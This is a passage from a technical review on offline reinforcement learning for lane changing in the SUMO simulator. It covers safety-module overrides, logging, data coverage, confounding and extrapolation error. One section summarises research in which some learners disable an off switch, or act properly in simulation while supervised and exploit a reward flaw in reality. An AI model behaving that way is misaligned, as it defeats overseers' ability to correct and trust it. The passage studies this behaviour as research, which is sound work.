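These results apply only partly to a fixed dataset, because it contains penalties only for the requests that the logging controller made. Krasowski and colleagues say more experiments are needed before they can give specific advice for offline learning.

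The penalty can also reflect how unsafe the request was. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes a penalty based on the difference between the requested and the corrected action. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often led to better policies than constant ones. The actions "left" and "keep lane" have no natural distance between them, but a developer could base the penalty on how far the gap falls short of the required one. In the earlier example, where SUMO requires 38.6 m, a 5 m gap is 33.6 m too short and a 37 m gap is 1.6 m too short.

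Whether the recorded trip continues after the penalty matters as much as the penalty's size. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a method that trains on the unsafe request with a penalty and then uses safe actions to end the run, without training on those final steps. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the car in the example is stuck for good. If the recorded trip continues after the blocked request, changing left is worth 6.49, still close to the 7.5 for keeping the lane. If the learner treats the request as the end of the trip, changing left is worth 0.74 − 1, or −0.26.

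A policy trained with override penalties learns to predict the module's decisions, including its mistakes. SUMO may block a lane change that would have ended well, and it allows very close cut-ins ahead of slower cars. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) mentions a planned but untested alternative, which is to simulate the outcome of the unsafe action and add the estimate to the training data.

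### Modified-action decision processes

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed mathematically how overrides affect different learning methods. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Langlois and Everitt add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s under policy π, and call the result a modified-action Markov decision process.

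Suppose a policy requests "left" with probability 0.6 and "keep lane" with probability 0.4. If the module blocks the left lane change, P_A is 0 for "left" and 1 for "keep lane". The function can depend on the whole policy as well as its choice in the current state, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it act.

In this model, the learner observes the executed action. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning then converges to the Q-values of the original process, as if there were no overrides. This happens because each update uses the true consequences of the executed action and takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, whether or not the module would allow them. The proof requires every action to be executed infinitely often in every state.

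Sarsa, a related on-policy method, replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of one next action. If that is the action the policy would choose, Sarsa converges to the same values as Q-learning. If it is the executed action, Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one. This version, called empirical Sarsa, may not converge because its equations do not always have a solution.

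Reward-maximising methods instead select for high total reward. Evolution strategies, for instance, try out many variations of a policy and favour those that score highest. The highest-scoring policy is fully adapted to the overrides and may act in ways that avoid them.

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in three small simulated worlds. In the first, a program performs a task either in a simulation or in reality, and can complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. When the program enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation and, if it exploits the flaw there, forces the program to abort and receive a reward of −3. In the second world, a supervisor may stop the program on its way to a goal unless the program first disables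 an off switch. In the third, the program can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random moves replace 90% of its actions.

| Method | Supervised task | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Enters reality, tries to exploit the flaw and is stopped | Leaves it on | Drinks |
| Sarsa with the policy's next action | Same as Q-learning | Leaves it on | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | Exploits the flaw in simulation, where nobody intervenes | Disables it | Avoids it |
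| Evolution strategies | Behaves properly in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | Disables it | Avoids it |

In the supervised task, each method learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Q-learning earned little reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider its behaviour preferable to that of evolution strategies because the supervisor can see the flaw in the reward. Q-learning is at a disadvantage in the whisky task, where it walks into a situation that makes it lose control of its actions.

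The Q-learning theorem assumes that the driving log records executed actions. The Q-values should then describe driving without the module, so changing into an occupied lane should have the value of a crash. But the theorem's condition fails for this action, because the module never lets the car execute it. If the module blocks every dangerous lane change, the theorem provides no assurance about the value of any of them.

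Recording requested actions makes the overrides part of the environment, so the ordinary theory of Q-learning applies. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it observed the actions before they were modified. This works only if the modification depends on the policy's choice in the current state. SUMO's module meets this condition because it checks the request against the surrounding traffic. The resulting Q-values are correct for a car with that module, including the margin of 0.01.

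Training on the requested actions is reasonable if the same safety module will always be present. Markgraf and colleagues prove for their filters that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. Once the module changes, Q-values learned from the requested actions no longer apply, because they describe the car with the old module.

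Empirical Sarsa requires the action executed at the following step, so a log of requested actions alone is not enough. Reward-maximising methods have to run each candidate policy, so they cannot learn from a fixed log of requested or executed actions.

### Which fields to record

A developer can postpone most of these decisions by recording more than the learner needs at first. With the following fields, the developer can change the convention, the penalty or the safety rule later without collecting new driving data.

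| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Requested action and the probability with which the controller chose it | Shows what the controller tried and how often it would try it |
| Executed action, measured from the car's lane before and after | Confirms what actually happened |
| Reason for the override | Separates dangerous requests from harmless ones |
| Gaps to the leader and follower in the target lane, their speeds, and the required gaps | Shows how far the request was from being allowed, and permits a check under other rules |
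| Speeds of nearby cars while the request is active | Shows whether other drivers made room |
| Speed reward and each penalty as separate numbers | Allows a new reward without new recordings |
| Collisions and teleports | Keeps crashes from passing as ordinary driving |
| Module settings and simulator version | Makes the overrides reproducible |

The reason for an override matters because a blocked request is not always dangerous. For example, a request to move left from the leftmost lane is blocked because there is no lane to enter. A learner that treats this request the same as one blocked by a car alongside will misjudge which requests are dangerous.

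SUMO may also block a request at first and carry it out later within the same two-second decision. A log with one entry per decision would show a successful lane change but not the delay or any braking by other drivers that made the change possible. The program should therefore record these fields at every simulation step.

Some simulators do not readily report why they changed a request. In *SUMO speed mode safety check result at intersections*, a post to SUMO's mailing list, Hriday asked how a program could detect that a safety check had overridden its speed command. Comparing the requested speed with the actual one shows that the command was overridden but not why, since several checks can lower the speed.

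A program can sometimes work out which limit reduced the requested speed by calculating each limit itself. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 15 m/s received a request for 24 m/s. A speed of 15.7 m/s half a second later suggests that the safe following speed was the limit, while 16.3 m/s suggests that the acceleration limit was. The cause remains uncertain if two limits are almost equal or the driver model adds random variation.

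Lane changes are easier to diagnose because a program can query SUMO through TraCI to check whether a leader, a follower or an overlapping car is blocking a change in a given direction. The query must run while the lane-change request is active, because the stored positions of nearby cars may not be enough to determine this afterwards.

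## Finding what the data leave out and filling the gaps

Comparing the requested and executed actions in a log shows which manoeuvres the safety module blocked. Whether the rest of the data are enough depends on the policy trained on them, because a cautious policy and an aggressive one reach different situations. Coverage measures therefore compare how often a state-action pair occurs in the recordings with how often the new policy would produce it.

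### Coverage as a ratio

The minimum requirement is overlap. If the new policy might take an action in some state, the logging controller must have had at least some chance of taking it there:

π_log(a | s) > 0 wherever π_new(a | s) > 0

A controller with fixed rules takes only one action in each state, so overlap fails wherever the new policy would choose a different one. A controller that picks at random from the three lane actions satisfies overlap for requested actions but not for executed actions, because the safety module reduces the probability of some of them to zero.

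Overlap treats an action that the controller took half the time the same as one it took once in a million steps. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure the difference with a concentrability coefficient. Let d_data(s, a) be a pair's share of the recorded transitions, and d_new(s, a) its share of the new policy's driving, with later steps discounted by γ. The coefficient is the largest ratio between the two:

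C = max d_new(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

Suppose traffic has only two states. In the open state the left lane is free, and in the tight state a faster car is close behind in that lane.

| State and action | Share of the data | Share under the new policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, keep lane | 0.600 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Open, change left | 0.300 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Tight, keep lane | 0.099 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
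| Tight, change left | 0.001 | 0.05 | 50 |

Here C is 50, and the dangerous manoeuvre alone determines it. If the module had blocked every left lane change in tight traffic, the log of executed actions would have a zero in the last row and C would be infinite.

Jiang and Xie prove an error bound for one way of estimating a policy's total reward from n recorded transitions. Up to a constant factor, the error is at most

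V_max / (1 − γ) · √( C · log(|F| / δ) / n )

where V_max is the largest possible total reward, |F| is the number of candidate Q-functions and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The error grows with the square root of C, so a policy with C = 50 needs 25 times as many transitions as one with C = 2 for the same bound. The proof assumes that the candidate functions can represent every intermediate step of the calculation, which nobody can verify for a neural network in traffic. C is therefore better for comparing two datasets than for predicting an error.

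The coefficient concerns single decisions, so the recordings don't have to contain whole trips that resemble the new policy's. Importance sampling, an older method, does need such trips, because it weights each recorded trip by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the controller was. If the controller picks among three actions with equal probability and the new policy always takes the same one, the weight after ten decisions can reach 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Q-learning can assemble a good trip from pieces of many bad ones, provided the state contains everything that affects what happens next.

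*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) distinguishes between data that cover one policy and data that cover every possible policy. Covering every policy takes far more data. In the example, a policy that spent all its time changing lanes to the left in tight traffic would have a ratio of 1,000. Covering one good policy would be enough, but the developer doesn't know before training which policy it will produce, so a check made only before training can miss gaps that affect that policy.

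A small C can also be misleading about safety. Suppose both the controller and the new policy make a particular fatal lane change once in a million decisions. The ratio is 1, but a log of 500,000 transitions more likely than not contains no example of it. The bound concerns only average reward, which such a rare event barely affects, so a safety audit has to count how many examples of each dangerous event the log contains.

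### Auditing a log

An audit divides the recordings into bins. For lane changes, useful dimensions are the gap to the follower in the target lane, how much faster that follower is, and the traffic density. Eight intervals for the gap, six for relative speed and three for density make 144 bins. Pairing each bin with each of three actions gives 432 cells, and 500,000 transitions would put an average of 1,157 in each. Adding eight intervals for the gap to the new leader cuts the average to 145, so a developer can't simply keep adding dimensions.

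The bin edges should follow the module's rule, since a wide bin can mix sufficient gaps with ones that are too short. In the Freiburg setup, a car at 18 m/s needs a 9 m gap to a follower at the same speed, 22.9 m to one at 21 m/s, 38.6 m at 24 m/s and 56.3 m at 27 m/s. Unless the follower is already braking, cells with shorter gaps contain no executed lane changes, however long the recording runs.

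For each bin, the developer counts how often each action was requested and, separately, how often it was executed. Ten consecutive transitions behind the same lorry are close to a single example, so it is better to count separate encounters than time steps. Rare outcomes are likely to appear only if the counts are high. If 1% of the lane changes in a bin end badly, the bin needs 299 lane changes for a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

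The developer next needs to find out which thin or empty cells the new policy would use. The developer can feed it the stored states and note what it requests, then let it drive in the simulator, where it will reach states that the controller never visited. Only the requests matter here, because the module stops the dangerous ones from being executed. Suppose the learning car is driving at 18 m/s and the follower at 24 m/s, and the counts are as follows.

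| Gap to the follower | Controller requested left | Module allowed it | New policy requests left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60 m | 800 times | 800 times | In 70% of cases |
| 20–40 m | 700 times | 40 times | In 35% of cases |
| 0–20 m | 600 times | Never | In 10% of cases |

The data don't cover the case in the bottom row. The middle row is more misleading, because its 40 successful changes happened under unusual conditions, when the gap was just over 38.6 m or the follower was already braking. A learner trained on only those 40 changes would treat a 30 m gap as safe.

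The developer should also count near misses, hard braking and recoveries. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is a common measure of a near miss. A follower 12 m behind and 6 m/s faster is 2 seconds from impact. In the Freiburg traffic, where no car brakes harder than 4.5 m/s², anything above 4 m/s² could count as hard braking. A recovery is a near miss followed by, say, ten seconds without a collision. The developer should log which car braked or steered to end the near miss, because other simulated drivers can prevent a collision even when the policy does nothing to avoid it. If the recordings contain no recoveries, the policy has no examples of how to get out of a dangerous situation.

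The pattern of the gaps points to their cause.

| Pattern in the audit | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few requests for an action | The controller's rules | Randomise the controller, mix several, or use other cars' manoeuvres |
| Many requests but no executions | The safety module | Relax the module in part of the simulated driving |
| A situation that no car on the road ever gets into | The traffic generator | Calibrate the traffic on real recordings and script rare events |
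| Identical states and actions with very different outcomes | Information missing from the state | Add inputs, or restrict what the controller can use |

The third pattern is the hardest to notice. If the simulator never produces a broken-down car in the fast lane, the audit will show no gap unless someone included a bin for that situation.

### Randomising the controller

The simplest way to make a controller try more actions is to let it choose at random, but the results depend on whether it chooses among high-level goals or short actions. In *Amortized Q-learning with Model-based Action Proposals for Autonomous Driving on Highways*, Mirchevska, Hügle and colleagues (2020) trained one policy to choose among gaps between cars and another to choose among three lane actions. For the first, they collected data by choosing purely at random among the gaps that a trajectory planner could reach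 safely within six seconds. The second policy chose an action every second, but a lane change took three seconds. A uniformly random controller would have repeated its choice at the next two decisions only one time in nine, so the data would have contained few complete lane changes. The researchers therefore sometimes gave the previous action a higher probability. Each dataset held about 500,000 transitions, or roughly 150 hours of driving.

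In a later study, *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mirchevska, Werling and Boedecker (2022) collected random driving data in two ways. They first recorded a car that picked random throttle and steering commands every 0.2 seconds. The car kept breaking its steering and acceleration limits, so it rarely got up to speed, and the policy trained on these data could not drive without failing. They then let the car pick a random target speed, a random sideways position and the time to reach each, and had a planner turn these into a smooth path. A policy trained on about 500,000 of these samples completed 80 test scenarios in SUMO without a collision and was faster than four comparison drivers, including SUMO's own.

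A planner that makes random driving usable also restricts it. In the 2020 study, the data contain no attempts to enter a gap in traffic that the planner rejected. Randomising therefore adds behaviour that the controller would not normally produce, but not behaviour that the safety check blocks.

### Learning from the other cars

A car can't keep changing lanes at random on a real road to collect data, so Surrogate-Q (Huegle et al., 2020) also learns from the manoeuvres of surrounding cars. It detects a lane change when another car's lane number differs between two consecutive steps. It then computes the reward the learning car would have received for the same action and updates the same Q-function. With an average of 12 other cars in range, 50,000 recorded scenes supply about 600,000 additional actions.

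The group trained Surrogate-Q on recordings from two simulated test drivers, one who changed lanes in 5% of actions and one who never did. With 280 hours from the first driver, Surrogate-Q outperformed DeepSet-Q, which learns only from the test car. With only 28 hours, DeepSet-Q got much worse, while Surrogate-Q still outperformed SUMO's rule-based driver in traffic of up to 60 vehicles. Surrogate-Q performed about as well on data from the driver who never changed lanes, so a camera on a motorway bridge could collect the data.

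The manoeuvres borrowed from other cars have their own weaknesses. The learning car's sensors reach 80 m, so if another car is 60 m ahead, the learning car sees only the first 20 m of road beyond that car and may miss the reason for its lane change. The learning car also doesn't know how fast the other driver wants to go. A driver with a top speed of 12 m/s gains nothing from a free lane and earns a reward of 0.49 for moving into it, which makes the lane change look less useful than it would be for a car aiming at 24 m/s. All these lane changes passed SUMO's gap check, so they add many safe examples but no dangerous ones.

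### Letting the simulated car crash

In 2022, Mirchevska and colleagues also varied the share of training transitions that ended in a collision or off the road, with five training runs for each share. Without any such transitions, the policy never learned to avoid other cars and collided after about 5 seconds, but it completed the test scenario with every other share they tried. A share of about 30% worked best, with roughly 26% of all transitions ending in a collision and 4% off the road. With larger shares, the policy became cautious and slow.

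This is the closest available evidence on the Freiburg lane-changing data, since it comes from the same university and simulator. The 30% figure probably won't apply to those data, because it depends on the penalty, which was only −0.5 here, and on how hard the failures are to avoid. Learning to stay on the road took far fewer examples than learning to avoid collisions.

To record failures in SUMO, a developer can switch off the gap check for part of the driving and log each collision as the penalised end of a trip, but most of that driving will be uneventful. Saving the simulator's state at every override and running the blocked request in a copy needs less simulated driving. In the audit example above, the module blocked 1,260 left changes. Simulating each for ten seconds would take 3.5 hours of simulated driving and fill the empty cells.

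These recordings show how SUMO's drivers respond to being cut off. Those drivers react according to the car-following model and never look away from the road, so a lane change that ends in a near miss in the simulator might end in a crash on a real road. Real drivers can also swerve or speed up in anger, which would change other outcomes.

### Mixing logging drivers

Another way to broaden the data is to combine recordings from drivers of different quality. Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025), in *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this at Toyota with a policy that drives from camera images. They recorded mainly with VAD, a network trained to imitate people, and added random noise of different strengths to its planned path. A second driver picked its path at random from 4,096 stored ones. The recordings include collisions, each with a penalty of −10. The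 table shows how the trained policies performed in 20 scenes with a sudden hazard and in 137 ordinary ones.

| Source of the training data | Collisions in hazard scenes | Route completed in ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| VAD, noise 0.1 | 30.6% | 36.7% |
| VAD, noise 0.2 | 45.0% | 40.7% |
| VAD, noise 0.4 | 69.4% | 70.9% |
| Random driver | 74.2% | 67.0% |
| VAD, noise 0.2 and 0.4 | 28.1% | 46.5% |
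| The same two with one-twelfth random driving | 56.5% | 46.7% |
| VAD, noise 0.2, and random driver in equal parts | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| VAD, noise 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 | 51.2% | 47.0% |

Mixing noise levels 0.2 and 0.4 led to far fewer collisions than using either level alone. Noguchi and Yamamoto conclude that a good dataset combines near-optimal driving with mistakes from which the car can recover. They suspect that random data fail because most random paths are absurd, such as swerving on a straight road. Driving straight then looks good by comparison, so the policy does it even when it should stop.

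The full set of results supports this less clearly than the headline figure does. VAD with a noise level of 0.1 did nearly as well on its own as the best mixture. Adding its data to that mixture raised the collision rate from 28.1% to 51.2%, which the theory of recoverable mistakes doesn't explain. With 20 hazard scenes and one reported figure for each dataset, some of these differences may be chance. The damage from random driving is more consistent, since every dataset that included it led to a collision rate above 55%.

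Even with the best mixture, Noguchi and Yamamoto also had to pull the policy towards a "pseudo-expert" path during training, interpolated from recordings of human drivers. Without this pull, a policy trained on the same data collided in 87.3% of hazard scenes. Changing the crash penalty also raised the collision rate, from 28.1% to 46.2% when the penalty was halved to −5 and to 37.2% when it was doubled to −20. All of these policies are far from roadworthy, and the one trained on the best mixture still collided in 51.1% of ordinary scenes.

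Random data worked for Mirchevska and colleagues in 2022 but failed in the Toyota study. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the Toyota study's random driver soon crashed or left its route. Its trips lasted 7.6 frames on average, compared with 11.3 for VAD with a noise level of 0.2, so the data contain few long stretches of good driving.

### Traffic that the simulator never creates

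None of these remedies changes how the other cars behave. The highD dataset, made up of drone recordings of German motorways, is one source of more realistic behaviour. Huegle and colleagues trained Surrogate-Q on its three-lane sections, keeping the five seconds before and after each lane change, which gave about 18,000 transitions with 4,000 lane changes. The policy did about as well in SUMO as one trained on 50,000 simulated transitions.

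Real recordings also can't show whether a lane change has helped a minute later, because each covers only about 420 m of road. A car at 24 m/s crosses that distance in 17.5 seconds, or about nine decisions of the Freiburg policy. The group also kept only the seconds around lane changes, which removed most of the moments when drivers considered a gap in traffic and didn't move into it.

A developer who needs longer trips can instead adjust the simulator's drivers to match the recordings. In *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fitted SUMO's car-following and lane-changing models to highD. For their test road near Cologne, they used one hour of traffic with 2,325 vehicles, 15.8% of which changed lanes. They trained several policies in this calibrated traffic, then programmed a car 100 to 300 m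 ahead to brake to a stop and stay there for three seconds. Collision rates rose from 1.4% to 24.8% and from 2.7% to 24.1% for two earlier methods, and from 0.1% to 1.0% for their own method, which also predicts the paths of nearby cars.

These policies learned by driving in the simulator, where they could try out their own choices, yet two of the three still failed about a quarter of the time in a situation that is rare in ordinary traffic. Calibration makes common behaviour more realistic, but an hour of normal traffic contains few emergencies. Developers have to script emergencies separately, and they can only script the ones they think of. Real traffic also contains very few crashes, so neither highD nor a simulator fitted to it replaces recordings made with the safety module relaxed.

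### Information that the controller had and the learner lacks

Data can mislead a learner even when every bin is full if there is a hidden confounder, which is something that influences both the recorded action and its outcome but is missing from the learner's input. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example from the video game Pong. A skilled player hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that can't see the opponent finds that centre shots nearly always score, so it plays them at the wrong time.

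The safety module can cause the same error in a lane-changing log. In the audit example, SUMO allows a change into a 30 m gap only if the follower is already braking. The Freiburg state contains no accelerations, so a learner that receives only executed actions can't detect that success depended on the braking. More data of the same kind would only reinforce the learner's mistake.

A random controller avoids this problem if the log stores its requests. It requests lane changes regardless of whether the follower is braking, so the logged requests into 30 m gaps include blocked ones in their true proportion. If the controller checks whether a change is possible before requesting it, its requests again depend on the hidden information.

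Rule-based drivers in CARLA have access to much more information than the policies that learn from them. According to *PlanRL* (2026), the built-in autopilot reads the simulator's true state, including the map, whereas a learner usually gets camera images or other sensor data. *LEAD* examined the effect on policies that imitate the rule-based driver PDM-Lite. PDM-Lite reacts to pedestrians hidden behind obstacles, so the learner's data show it braking for no visible reason. It also has other cars' exact speeds and passes them with margins that are too small for a policy relying on a camera.

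The researchers changed the controller that produces the training data, not the learner. The new controller ignores road users outside the learner's view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns. It drives about as well as the old one, but the score of the policy trained on its data rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on a benchmark with long routes. On a benchmark with short routes, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The experiment used imitation learning, and nobody has yet shown the same gain for Q-learning on such data. The change is easy to copy, however, because it only requires the controller to use the same inputs as the learner.

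If the controller has to keep using information that the learner lacks, another input can sometimes replace it. In an example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a driver reacts to the horns of other cars, which the learner can't hear. A learner that sees the cars ahead, behind and to the side can infer when a horn would sound and match the driver's reward of 1. Without the side view, it gets 0.5 whatever it does. Additional inputs can also make imitation worse. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes an experiment based on highD in which the weather is hidden. The successful imitator used only the speed of the car in front and ignored another measurement that the weather also affected.

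Li and colleagues change the learning rule instead. Their method, Causal-DQN, updates the estimated value of the recorded action as usual. It also updates the value of every action the demonstrator did not take, as if that action had led to the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. They tested it on 12 Atari games with part of the screen masked. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, it averaged 1.04, against 0.10 for ordinary deep Q-learning from the same demonstrator. The demonstrator kept supplying new data throughout training, so the method was not learning from a fixed log.

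This rule would heavily penalise rare manoeuvres. In the running example, changing left is worth 9.74 and keeping the lane 9.52. Suppose the worst case is worth 6.75 and the controller changed left 5% of the time in this state. The worst case then gets 95% of the weight in the estimate for changing left, which falls to 6.90, while the estimate for keeping the lane falls only to 9.38, so the car never overtakes. If the controller had chosen each action half the time, the estimates would be 8.25 and 8.14, and the car would still move left. Protection against hidden confounding therefore requires a controller that takes every action often, but if it chooses those actions at random, there is little confounding to protect against.

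A developer who can't record the data again can still estimate how strong the hidden influence would have to be to overturn a result. Sensitivity analysis does this with a factor Γ, which limits how much a hidden variable may change the odds of an action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes medical applications in which conclusions about a single decision held up for Γ above 5, but became uninformative near 1.5 when confounding could affect every decision. The second case applies to a car that decides every two seconds. The method fails for a log of executed actions, because the module changes the odds of a lane change from zero to a positive value, which no finite Γ allows.

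## Why Q-values go wrong for actions the data never show

A Q-network outputs a value for every action in every state. If the log doesn't contain an action in a given state, its value there is a guess based on other states and actions, and researchers call the error in that guess extrapolation error. When the log records only executed actions, the values of all lane changes that the safety module blocked are guesses. Q-learning then uses these guesses to calculate the values of actions in the log.

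### How one wrong estimate spreads

In an illustrative case with the Freiburg reward and γ = 0.9, a car has a desired speed of 24 m/s but is stuck at 15 m/s. Its reward is 1 − 9/24 = 0.625 per step, for a discounted total of 6.25 if it stays stuck forever. The log contains many similar states in which the left lane was free. Changing left in those states gave a reward of 0.615 and led to open road with a value of 10, so the action's value estimated from the data is 0.615 + 0.9 × 10, or about 9.6.

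Suppose instead that a car travelling at 24 m/s is 30 m behind in the left lane. SUMO requires a gap of about 49 m, so the log contains no left change in this state. Training only reduces the network's error on recorded state-action pairs, so nothing corrects its estimate for changing left here. The inputs are also similar to those of a safe state. Huegle and colleagues divide distances by the 80 m sensor range, so moving the follower from 49 m to 30 m changes one input by only 0.24. The network may well output 9.6 again.

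A greedy policy, which always picks the action with the highest Q-value, then picks the unsafe change. The cars may collide if there is no safety module. If a module blocks the change, the car stays where it is and the policy keeps picking the same action, earning 0.615 per step, or 6.15 in total.

The error also spreads to the previous state, in which the car kept its lane. The log may contain thousands of examples of lane keeping, but the update for that action uses the highest estimate in the next state, so its value becomes 0.625 + 0.9 × 9.6, or about 9.3 instead of 6.25. If no other estimate is wrong, the error shrinks by a tenth with each further step back. Ten decisions before the tight gap, or 20 seconds in the Freiburg setup, about 1.2 of the original 3.4 remains.

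This can cause wrong decisions even where the data are good. Suppose in the earlier state the car could have moved right and driven at a steady 20 m/s, which is worth 0.615 + 0.9 × 8.33, or about 8.1. That is more than the true value of 6.25 for staying behind the slow car, but less than the inflated 9.3. The policy therefore stays in its lane and waits for a gap that the module prevents it from using.

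Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the spread as a bound. Let ζ_k be the total error of an estimate after k rounds of updates, and δ_k the error that the latest round of fitting adds. Then

ζ_k(s, a) ≤ δ_k(s, a) + γ · max E[ ζ_{k−1}(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the actions a′. Training keeps δ small for recorded pairs only, and the second term carries the large errors of unrecorded pairs back to them.

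The update can overestimate Q-values even when the guesses are not too high on average. When both neighbouring lanes are blocked, all three requests are worth about 6.25. If the three estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 7.1, and the update uses that one because it takes the maximum.

Because the dataset is fixed, no new driving corrects the error, and more training can make it worse. The estimates for all three actions share most of the network, so raising the value of keeping the lane can also raise the value of changing left, which in turn raises the next target. No correct Q-value in this example can exceed 10, so an estimate of 50 would be obviously wrong, but a wrong estimate of 9.6 would look normal.

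### The experiments on learning without exploration

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced the term "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Besides missing data, they list two causes. A small sample may contain no example of a rare outcome such as a crash, so Q-values estimated from it can be wrong. Training also draws transitions uniformly from the log, so the network fits situations that are common in the log best, even if the new policy spends more of its time in ones that are rare there.

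Researchers tested DDPG, a standard off-policy method for continuous actions, on simulated robots such as the one-legged Hopper. DDPG trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to output the action with the highest estimate. The researchers trained it on four kinds of dataset without letting it act.

| Dataset | How it came about | Result for DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything one learner recorded over a million steps, with strong random noise added to its actions | Worse than the learner that made the data, with unstable value estimates |
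| Concurrent | The growing record of one learner, shared with a second learner that never acts | The second learner did much worse in every Hopper trial |
| Imitation | A million steps from a trained expert | Failed to learn, with rapidly diverging value estimates |
| Imperfect demonstrations | 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, with noise on its other actions | Performed poorly, as did imitation learning |

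The concurrent result is the most surprising, because both learners used the same algorithm and data. They differed in their starting weights and in which one chose the actions. The acting learner's mistakes entered the data and corrected its estimates, while the other learner's mistakes never did.

The expert's data failed because an expert takes nearly the same action every time it reaches a given state. The learner had a well-supported Q-value for that action but only guesses for the others, and it soon began to favor the others. Kumar and colleagues found that adding more expert data did not fix this. On a simulated running robot, the learned policy scored below zero while its Q-values were very large.

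Fujimoto and colleagues also give a small example. In state A, the first action earns 1 and leads to state B. In B, the second action earns 0 and leads back to A. The log shows only this ideal behaviour, so it contains one example of each action. A method that values an action by its recorded examples gives the first action a value of 1/(1 − γ²) in both states. If γ is 0.9, this is about 5.3, while the second action gets about 4.7. The method therefore chooses the first action in B too, where that action earns nothing.

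A log of executed lane changes has the same defect, even if the logging controller drove at random. Every left change in the log passed the safety module's check, so in terms of danger the log resembles a careful expert's.

### What later studies confirmed and revised

Limiting a policy to three manoeuvres, where DDPG has to search a continuous range of actions, does not prevent this problem if the data came from a single player that usually takes the same action in a given situation. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested learning from such data on nine Atari video games, in which the player chooses from a short list of actions. They recorded 10 million transitions from one partly trained player. Deep Q-learning (DQN) and two of its variants performed poorly, and their value estimates were unstable.

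More varied data gave a very different result. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used everything that DQN agents had recorded while learning 60 Atari games, from their first attempts onwards, or 50 million transitions per game. Offline DQN with a newer optimiser reached a median score of 112% of a fully trained online agent's, and the best variant reached 124%. These are peak scores, found by testing in the games at intervals during training. A developer who can't test the policy during training might stop at a worse point.

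Agarwal and colleagues also trained on smaller portions of the data for five of the games. With 10% of the data, two of the DQN variants still did about as well as the online player on most of these games, but with 1% they did drastically worse. That 1% is 500,000 transitions, the size of the main Freiburg dataset. A lane-changing state is much simpler than a video game screen, so learning needs fewer transitions, but the result is still a reason not to assume that 500,000 is plenty.

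Unreliable estimates in the update, which Kumar and colleagues saw as a key source of the failures, don't fully explain them. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games and again found that the learner that never acts generally fails. They then calculated its update targets from the acting learner's estimates. It no longer overestimated values, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. In the lane-changing example, such targets would bring the estimate for the earlier state back from 9.3 to 6.25, but nothing would correct the estimate of 9.6 for the unsafe change itself, so the policy would still request it.

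In another test, the researchers copied a well-trained network, let the original keep playing without further training, and trained the copy on the resulting data. The copy played well at first but quickly got worse, again except in the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the network's wrong generalisation to actions with little data, and that the update amplifies the error. Only about 12 of the 57 games showed strong overestimation, so normal-looking Q-values are weak evidence that a policy is sound.

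Several of their results bear on how to record data:

- The passive learner came closer to the acting one when the acting one chose more of its actions at random. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference, which suggests that varied traffic can't replace varied manoeuvres.
- More training on the same data made the policy worse. A larger store of data mostly delayed the decline.
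- Replacing 10% to 20% of the data with the learner's own play closed much of the gap, and replacing half closed it completely.

A developer could apply the last result by running the learned policy in the simulator and recording some trips. But if the safety module stays on and the log stores executed actions, those trips will still contain none of the blocked lane changes.

### What the smaller of two estimates can do

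To guard against overestimation, Huegle and colleagues used the lower of two networks' predictions in the update targets. Suppose one network predicts 9.6 for the unsafe left change and the other predicts 7.0. The target for the state before it is then 0.625 + 0.9 × 7.0, or about 6.9, which is much closer to 6.25 than 9.3 is.

The rule comes from TD3, a successor to DDPG, and some evidence supports it. Agarwal and colleagues repeated a version of the final-buffer experiment and found that TD3 clearly outperformed both offline DDPG and the agent that generated the data. But Kumar and colleagues found that TD3 failed on data from a near-optimal policy, which, in their words, "does not illustrate mistakes".

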